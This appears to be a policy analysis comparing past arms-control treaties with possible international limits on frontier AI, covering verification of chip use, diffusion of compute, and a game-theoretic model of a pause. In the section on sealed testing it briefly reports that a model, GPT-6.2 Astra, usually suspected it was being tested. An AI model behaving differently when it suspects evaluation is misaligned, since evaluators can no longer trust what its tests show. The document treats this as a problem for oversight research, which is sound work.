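Syria violated the treaty but still gave up a large part of its arsenal, so the violations don't show that the treaty had no effect. The threat of force probably explains the disarmament better than the treaty does, although the treaty supplied the inspectors and a set of rules Syria could accept.

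States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs as weapons, but the convention gave nobody the power to inspect. A party that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began to expand its weapons programme. It created an organisation called Biopreparat, which appeared to do civilian research on drugs and vaccines while developing weapons. At its height the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only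 after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The United States, by contrast, kept its promise, but President Richard Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. There is therefore little sign that the treaty changed either superpower's behaviour. It did not reassure the Soviet side either, because many people in the Soviet programme assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The treaty may have helped make biological weapons disreputable, since no state now openly claims to have them, but that evidently did not stop the Soviet Union, which could hide its work.

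### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The NPT allows five of these countries to keep their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has its weapons.

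Every country that now has nuclear weapons, though the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not allow it to have them, is outside the treaty or claims to have left. We would expect this if the treaty restrained its members, but also if it restrained nobody and states that wanted the bomb declined to join. As Raustiala points out, the NPT requires many countries only to keep doing what they already do.

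Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They used states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to accept such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT parties with non-parties. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a count of members, and it suggests that some security treaties have worked despite the average result for such treaties in Hoffman and colleagues' review.

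The comparison is not conclusive, because it may not account for the most important motive, the desire for a bomb. A government that readily signs treaties on fishing or patents may still want one. American pressure and protection also helped limit proliferation. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon a weapons programme, and it depended on American troops for its defence. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were parties to the treaty. The treaty probably made proliferation less common, but alliances and threats helped a good deal.

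### How frontier AI compares

Four features help to explain why these treaties had such different results.

| Feature | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A few countries made most of them | Two states had most of the declared stocks | Few large programmes, but many capable laboratories | Few states could make the material for a bomb |
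| Substitutes | Other chemicals | Conventional weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons | An ally's protection, for some states |
| Detectable violations | Yes, from air samples, but after years | Often, through inspections and samples | Rarely | Often, but inspectors missed some programmes |
| Rewards for joining | Trade and money | Trade in chemicals | Very little | Help with civilian nuclear power |

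The small number of producers is the feature of AI that most favours an agreement. Developers in two countries build most frontier models, and a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, base their proposal for a global "pause button" on this concentration. They would apply controls where companies make and sell chips and where developers use them. But with so few producers, either the United States or China could make a limit fail by staying out.

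AI compares worst with CFCs on the availability of substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the replacement. Nobody yet knows how to build a general model that is as capable as the best ones and demonstrably safe. A government that wants general models for hacking or military planning would find specialised ones a poor replacement. If researchers developed a safe method that cost only slightly more, an agreement would become much easier to reach and to keep, so even people who doubt that a treaty is possible now have a practical reason to fund safety research.

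Countries without frontier developers could rely on access to someone else's model instead of building their own, much as some allies of the United States rely on its nuclear weapons. They would need confidence that access will continue, and the delay of Anthropic's Fable 5 weakened that confidence.

How easily a violation can be detected depends on what states have promised. A large data centre is harder to hide than an anthrax laboratory, but a new training method is easier to hide than either. The speed of detection also matters. Scientists took about six years to expose the new CFC-11 emissions, a delay the ozone layer could withstand, but a state that broke a limit on AI training might need only months to gain a decisive lead.

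Rewards for joining could work well on most countries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, including Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies of chips and other essential inputs to non-members. As with the ozone trade ban, the pressure to join would depend on members' share of the market. For advanced chips, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would probably be enough to start.

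Withholding chips would put much less pressure on the states that matter most. The United States designs most of the chips and would not cut off its own supply. China already faces American restrictions, so threatening to impose them would have much less effect. An offer to relax them might still appeal to Beijing, but it will be worth less if Chinese companies learn to make comparable chips. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the leading powers agree on what stability would look like. An earlier American plan for international control of nuclear technology failed because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve the American lead. The main reason for China or the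 United States to accept a limit on AI would have to be that the other accepted it too.

Rewards can also spread the technology a treaty is meant to control. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s in return for a promise to use it peacefully, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Advanced chips carry the same risk, because a country could accept them for hospitals and universities and later use them to train a banned model. Suppliers could reduce the risk by offering time on computers in monitored data centres instead of chips, since they could then cut off a country that broke its promise. But the countries that most want help with AI often fear depending on a supplier that could cut them off.

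## Whether compliance can be checked

A supplier can cut off a country for training a banned model only if it can tell what the country's computers are doing, and any other penalty in an AI agreement depends on the same knowledge. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement. A party might have to prove where its chips are, that known chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run, that a test result comes from the model in question, or that nobody in the country is doing restricted research.

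Few agreements would require all of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that to enforce a cap on the number of chips a country owns, inspectors would have to look for hidden chips but would not need to know what the declared ones were doing. Rules that require an action are also easier to check than bans, because a company can show that it ran a safety test, while a government can show that it has no secret data centre only by letting others look for one. Testing standards that a coalition might adopt are therefore easier to verify than a treaty that limits development.

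A treaty's checks are only about as good as the weakest of them, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to discover. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run on known chips but a 40% chance of finding hidden ones. A cheating government would use hidden chips, so inspectors would catch only about 40% of violations.

### Finding the chips

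*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a well-hidden building may escape notice. Inspectors could begin with existing methods by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none are removed.

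Chips could also report their location. A chip would reply to signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Inspectors would not have to visit the owner and would learn only the chip's general area, but the method depends on protecting the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies. Chips sold before the agreement are a problem for both methods, because inspectors would have to work out where they went.

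The lower the limit on operations in a training run, the smaller the sites inspectors must be able to find. The number of operations equals the number of chips, times each chip's top speed, times the share of that speed it achieves in practice (its utilisation), times the length of the run. With a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a utilisation of 40%, 10,000 chips would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and about 8,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ in a year.

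| Training limit | Chips that reach it in 90 days | Chips that reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban in MIRI's draft treaty | About 320 | About 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's presumption of systemic risk | About 3,200 | About 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 | About 8,000 |

Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations must be able to find as few as 8,000 undeclared chips if they expect no run to last longer than a year. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could combine for one large run. One such site would perform about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so two would together exceed the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to register sites with far fewer than 8,000 chips and add up the operations they perform.

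MIRI's draft sets a much lower limit, requiring registration above 16 H100s. On these figures, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level. The earlier estimate of two years assumed that each chip delivered a full 10¹⁵ operations a second, so negotiators would need to agree on what utilisation to assume before they could define a small site. They would also need to revise that definition over time, because if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, after two years about 900 chips could do what 8,000 did at the start.

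### Accounting for what known chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owner to account for how the chips were used. In 90 days, 10,000 chips supply 21.6 million chip-hours. The owner lists its jobs, and inspectors rerun random samples to check whether they produce the claimed results. They then calculate whether the unaccounted-for hours are enough for a forbidden training run.

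If inspectors can account for 90% of the computation, the other 10% is about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is far below 10²⁶ but about three times the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft. To rule out a run at that limit, they would have to account for about 97%. In a country with a million declared chips, they would have to account for more than 99% to rule out a year-long run of 10²⁶ operations.

That precision is hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If inspectors assumed 30% when the chips achieved 40%, they would miss a quarter of the operations.

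Restricting what the chips can do could make such precise accounting less important. Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little traffic, but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run, where chips constantly exchange updates. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the company's code.

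### Proving that a test is genuine

When one country tests another's model, it needs to know that it has been given the right one. The developer needs to know that the testers will not steal the model, and the testers may want to keep their questions secret so that nobody can prepare the model in advance.

Confidential Computing could meet much of this need. It creates a sealed area in a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and neither side can see the other's data. The chip then signs the result. If the same method confirms that the deployed model has the same trained parameters as the tested one, the result applies to the model people use. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that willing partners can use the method, but Scher and Thiergart doubt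 that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

A genuine test can still mislead if the model suspects that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected this, so even a perfect seal around the chip would not show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, intended for checking compliance with rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months. They believe each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would cover one another's gaps. The table shows the state of each layer in July 2025.

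| Layer | What it reveals | What it could miss alone | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that a chip ran | Work on chips with weak or missing security features | Some versions on sale, but probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that passes between chips | Traffic that the tap cannot reach or read | Analysis unsolved; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
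| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and other physical signs of activity, for comparison with declared jobs | Undeclared work small enough to fall within the margin of error | Analysis unsolved; also needs secure computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about and choose to report | Projects with few, loyal staff | Close to ready |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Projects whose staff lie convincingly | Simple, with precedents |
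| National intelligence | Evidence from human sources, communications and computer networks | Well-guarded projects | Already in use, though other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |

The first layer relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could record what produced each model. This layer would show more about a chip's work than any other, but the evidence would come from the chip being checked. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies of this general kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

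Network taps and outside sensors avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both governments can examine. A tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep samples or analyse the data as it passed. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to confirm from such data that the chips ran only the declared program. Power meters are much simpler, but different numbers of operations can use the same amount of power.

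The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. They work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, together they would expose it about 66% of the time. But a small, loyal team would be hard for all three to expose, so the combined chance could be much closer to 30%. Adding a technical layer would probably help more than adding another way to question the same staff.

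Baker and colleagues describe how ready the methods are by the problems still to be solved. Scher and Thiergart give rough times instead, and in 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device would be a secure processor attached to an AI chip, in an enclosure that disabled the chip if anyone tampered with it. Most of the other methods they reviewed needed years of research.

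A typical treaty in the earlier comparison took 34 months to negotiate, so such a device could be ready before the treaty text if governments paid for the work when negotiations began. Producing enough devices would take longer, since precise checks might require one for each of millions of chips. Funding has been small for a task this large. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for this kind of device in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

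Even good checks will produce false alarms. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of honest sites, checking 1,000 of them would produce ten false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a temporary pause or impose partial penalties. That seems sensible, although a government might use each step to gain time.

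### Restricted research

Research is harder to check than training because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less than the capacity of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. Eight of the chips in the earlier calculation would perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

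Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some important ones show their full value only at scale. Someone with a few hidden chips would therefore often need a large cluster to confirm or use a discovery. Inspectors could check training on monitored clusters for undisclosed methods. This would let them detect the use of forbidden research on most large computers, even if they had missed the research itself, but not in a large secret data centre.

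Scher catalogues 28 possible measures, though five discourage or prevent violations rather than detect them. The measures for known companies include software that reads code and alerts inspectors only to possible violations. Inspectors could also work inside the companies full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic and OpenAI already accept something similar, though from evaluators they chose themselves. A cheaper measure would have five or more employees from different departments sign statements that no restricted research was under way, though this would be more likely to catch carelessness than a determined conspiracy.

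Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could combine similar payments with asylum for informants and their families, who might otherwise face punishment at home. It could also let members demand an inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. No party to that convention has ever used this right, which suggests that governments find it politically damaging to accuse one another.

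These methods will become weaker if AI systems take over the research. A secret project now needs both computers and rare experts, and Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. An AI system doing their work would have no family to protect and might have no reason to confess. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than it would be decent to monitor people, but only on computers they knew about. Finding secret data centres, which Scher already considers the hardest problem, would therefore matter even more.

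Imperfect checks could still slow research a great deal. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. If progress fell in proportion, ten years of illegal research at 10% would achieve about as much as one year does now. That slowdown would be useful during a pause of a few years but less reassuring over decades. The estimate is speculative, and criminal law would not deter a government running its own secret project.

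### When openness makes a state less safe

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop, yet they seldom do. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that states refuse because inspectors learn more than whether the other side is cheating. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it.

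A workable agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces. Suppose a state would gain 6 units by cheating undetected and lose 4 if caught. It can expect to gain from cheating if the chance of detection is below 60%. If the most access the state considers safe to grant gives inspectors only a 50% chance of detecting cheating, no agreement is possible. A better inspection method that raised the chance to 70% with the same access would make one possible.

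Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced Washington that the programmes had ended, and the United States invaded in 2003.

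The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some of the largest races, but it may not have caused all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety. Leaders may also have cited spying as an excuse to avoid limits they disliked for other reasons.

Their theory predicts that inspections will be riskier for some parts of an AI agreement than for others. The risk is higher when the thing to be checked is small, quick to produce, hard to tell from civilian goods or close to other secrets. A large data centre, like a warship, is big and slow to build, so foreign governments can often find it without help. Knowing its location could help an enemy plan sabotage, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases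 were.

The work inside a data centre is much more sensitive. A data centre that serves ordinary customers can look the same from outside as one that trains a banned model, so inspectors need some view of its work. That access could expose the model, the training methods and users' private data, which are all in the same place. An inspector who copied the model's trained parameters would have the model itself, a risk that inspecting a battleship does not carry. The country with the better models has more to fear from such theft, while the other country may worry more about revealing how far behind it is.

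Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to compromise security less in a country with a free press and civilian sites than in one where the government conceals much of its business. By that reasoning, China would find the same inspection more threatening than the United States would, although American data centres that hold military or intelligence work would be sensitive too. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that states do not want arms control to limit a technology's valuable civilian uses. The same AI chips may serve a hospital, a bank and an army in one day.

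AI has one advantage over older military technology because computers can examine information without showing it to a person. If inspectors received only a pass or a fail from a sealed test, a country could prove a great deal while revealing little. This could ease the conflict between openness and security more than any improvement in missile inspection could. But the checks that would best protect secrets need more research, and those that governments could use soon tend to be more intrusive, apart from whistleblower programmes and simple chip counts.

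Coe and Vaynman's model fits restricted research worst. It assumes that inspectors with enough access are certain to detect cheating, so an agreement is always possible if openness carries no military risk, however tempting it is to cheat. That assumption is a fair simplification for factories and ships, but it does not hold for an idea in a researcher's head. Inspectors who get closer to finding such an idea will also see more of the company's legitimate secrets.

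The choice of inspectors could reduce the risk of theft. The joint inspections in MIRI's draft treaty would put American and Chinese officials in each other's data centres, and a company would probably fear theft less from a neutral body than from a rival government. But a neutral body would have no spies of its own, so it might need tips from governments. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

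Better methods will not help governments that do not want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it. That is true of a treaty, but governments can develop sealed tests and secure devices before they decide what to sign. This early work could matter, judging by the negotiations over medium-range missiles in the 1980s. Coe and Vaynman find that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree while they considered inspections too dangerous, and accepted them once they judged the danger to be mild. Companies could start using sealed tests now to protect their models from theft, which would give governments evidence of how well the tests work before they have to rely on them against a rival.

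## How the spread of compute and models changes the design of an agreement

Inspectors can check only the computers they know about, and training a model of a given capability takes fewer computers each year. Diffusion is the spread of chips, models and methods from the leading developers to others. It therefore gives more countries and companies the means to break a limit and leaves everyone else less time to respond. Its speed depends on what is spreading. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but they can't stop someone from downloading a model, and a researcher who changes jobs can take a training method along without copying a file.

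### Chips and rented computers

AI computing power is still concentrated in the United States, where 72% of the world's total since 2022 has ended up, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research institute Epoch AI. About 10% has ended up in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

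Whether anyone outside those five companies can train a dangerous model depends on how much computing power they have, not on their share of the world's total. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total grew 2.5-fold while their share fell from 37% to 29%, they would still have almost twice as much computing power as before.

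China cannot yet replace foreign chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

Smugglers have filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made one estimate from indictments and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, and another from the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. The two estimates overlap, but the total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists have detected, which might be 10% or 80%.

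Even the middle estimate of 660,000 chips is large by the standards of a treaty. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 8,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, so 660,000 could complete about 80 such runs at once. A single secret project on that scale is unlikely because many buyers hold the chips, but inspectors would have to find out where all the chips went.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the smuggling estimate leaves out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies rent in total, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent, which sets an upper limit on Chinese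 use. Access narrowed in November 2026, when the new American licensing rule took effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners abroad also face a quota that reserves 51% for non-Chinese customers.

Renting is easier to reverse than smuggling because an operator can cut off a tenant the same day, but the operator has to know who the tenant is and what the tenant is doing at other sites. Two features of the American rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), would be useful in an international agreement. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Without that provision, a developer could split a run among several small sites. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use later changes; otherwise, a developer could wait until nobody was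 watching the chips before changing their use.

Controls on new sales also do not affect chips a country already has. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. A government that wanted to break a limit could reassign chips from advertising or customer service without buying any.

### Published and copied models

A country with too few chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Both figures are averages over particular tests, so a specific ability could spread earlier or later than these estimates.

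Developers can also copy a model without access to its trained parameters. In distillation, they send a strong model many questions and train a weaker one on the answers. The copy is rarely as good as the original, but it costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. They can do this without moving chips across a border or breaking into a computer. The original developer can look for suspicious accounts and limit how many questions each may ask, but a determined copier can open more accounts, and strict limits annoy paying customers.

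A developer can match the leader by copying it but can't overtake it that way. If every frontier developer paused development, published models would nearly catch up with the frontier and then improve only as fast as their makers' own research allowed. A pause would therefore do more to prevent new dangers than to contain those that the best models already pose, which could become widespread within months.

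Suppose that each company offering a dangerous capability has a 1% chance each year of letting someone misuse it disastrously. With five independent companies, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5% a year. With 100, it is about 63%, even if no company becomes more careless. This is Barrett's weakest-link problem. The harm also depends on what an attacker still lacks. Someone with a model's instructions for a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, so controls on equipment and materials could keep the 1% from rising.

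Cybercrime, by contrast, can grow with the number of AI agents, because a criminal who runs more of them can attack more victims. That number may rise faster than chip counts suggest. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026. If open-weight models followed four to seven months behind, they would have matched its hacking ability between August and November. Burnham reported a jump in AI-assisted attacks for November, which fits that timing, but he did not say which models the attackers used, so his report is weak evidence that the spread of open-weight models caused the jump.

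### Why a fixed limit ages

Scher and colleagues put the growth in training efficiency at threefold a year, which is at the low end of published estimates. The highest is 60-fold. The estimates differ so much partly because a method may save a lot of compute on one task and little on another, or work only in large training runs.

The table shows how many operations would achieve the same result as 10²⁶ operations did at the start. The last column assumes the same chip speed and utilisation as before.

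| Efficiency gain each year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Chips needed for a 90-day run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | About 32,000 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 150 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | One, for about two weeks |

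The last row is a reason to doubt that a 60-fold gain could continue for three years, since one chip would then replace 32,000. But even at a threefold gain, the limit would be 27 times too loose after three years. Finke accepts that even a cap on training compute set below the level in common use would not pause AI development, because better methods and training data would still advance it.

Growth in the number of chips makes monitoring even harder. The 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could form about 600 groups of 32,000. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year for three years while the required group shrank to 1,200 chips, there would be enough chips for about 260,000 groups. Most would never be used to train anything dangerous, and many could not be, because their chips are in different places. Still, inspectors who could once concentrate on a few hundred possible sites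 would have to monitor far smaller ones.

### Li Gan's agreement clock

Larger stocks of chips also shorten the response window, the time a compliant party has to act on a violation before the violator gains a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper by the economist Gan (2026), models how this would affect a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The scenario is illustrative and does not predict how long a real treaty would last.

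Gan starts with a leader that stops while the follower continues. Let G be the gap in capability between them. Each month the follower closes an amount a through its own research and a share d of the remaining gap through diffusion. The gap therefore shrinks by a + dG a month, and the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the gap is 30 points, the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes 13% of the gap a month. At first the follower gains 1 + 3.9 = 4.9 points a month, and at that speed it would need about six months. But diffusion slows as there is less left to copy. When the gap is down to 10 points, it adds only 1.3 a month. The formula gives ln(4.9)/0.13, or about 12 months.

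A leader can stop for longer than the length of its lead before the follower catches up, if the follower depends heavily on copying. In Gan's main example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If it supplied none and the follower kept pace through its own research, a six-month lead would last six months.

If both countries pause and the follower later restarts in secret, the gap is the same as on the first day, but the follower has more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years, although neither country has visibly gained on the other.

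Whether the follower would cheat depends on the chance of being caught in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. If the chance of being caught in time is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no better than cooperating once p reaches about 32%.

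To connect that probability with the response window, Gan treats discovery as a random event. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the required discovery rate.

Countries will also accept monitoring only if they lose no more from it than they gain from cooperating. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and in Gan's example it loses 27 for each unit of m, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An m of 0.056 is enough to deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

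| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed, compared with the start | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.69 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 2.09 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1, so at month 18.9 both countries would begin to prefer racing to paying for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they could keep cooperating until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up before it ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, they could not begin cooperating. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so on these assumptions it would need much cheaper monitoring or some way to slow the loss of time.

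### What drives the dates

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements. The 81% share for diffusion is calculated from those judgements, not measured. Gan chose the payoffs himself, and he says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The payoffs strongly affect the result. If the leader expected 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the result would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

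Cooperation would also fail sooner if computing power grew faster. If it doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would fail after month 10.9. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new chips doubles about every nine months worldwide, so cooperation might last longer than in Gan's main example. But in Gan's analysis, the follower speeds up only through more chips and better models. If outsiders published more efficient methods during the pause, a secret programme could catch up sooner.

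In the model, being overtaken during the pause counts as a decisive loss. That makes sense if a country could use a brief lead to disable its rival's computers, but less sense if what matters is who first builds AI that surpasses human scientists. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader's frozen level, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to surpass human scientists.

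A more severe view of the risks can also make agreement harder. In the scenario on which Gan bases his example, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leading country would rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing, so its threat to restart would not deter violations. Safety research would make the threat credible after about six months, but at the original monitoring cost the countries could cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

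Deterrence in this model also leaves a cheat with a 68% chance of success. A government that thinks one successful violation could be irreversible will want a lower chance, but reducing it to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspections might expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

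The specific months therefore deserve little confidence. The conclusion that a pause becomes harder to protect as chips accumulate is better supported, because the response window shrank in every variation Gan tried that had a window to begin with.

### Whether diffusion defeats limits

Sceptics can argue that a limit mainly restrains those who obey it. Smugglers may have supplied a third of China's AI computing power despite American controls. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, and efficiency gains could allow banned training by groups too small for inspectors to find. Careful developers would meanwhile have stopped, so after years of surveillance and lost benefits, a treaty could end with less careful developers holding the same capabilities.

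Supporters can reply that followers slow down when they have less to copy. They can also point out that smuggling flourished under controls that only one side wanted. Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled chips is not illegal within China. If Beijing joined a treaty and wanted it to work, Chinese police would close the market for these chips. That would not help if the Chinese government itself cheated, but it would make a large private project much harder. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, the smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's stock.

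The sceptics are right about capabilities already in published models, where an agreement can do little except limit the damage. For capabilities that nobody has yet reached, the evidence suggests that diffusion determines how long a limit can last. New frontier models still require large numbers of chips, most of which are in a few places. This advantage will probably decline, so anyone who wants a limit has reason to agree on one early. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States could control frontier development through its own laws as long as it has a secure lead in chips and protects its models well. Diffusion also gradually removes that option.

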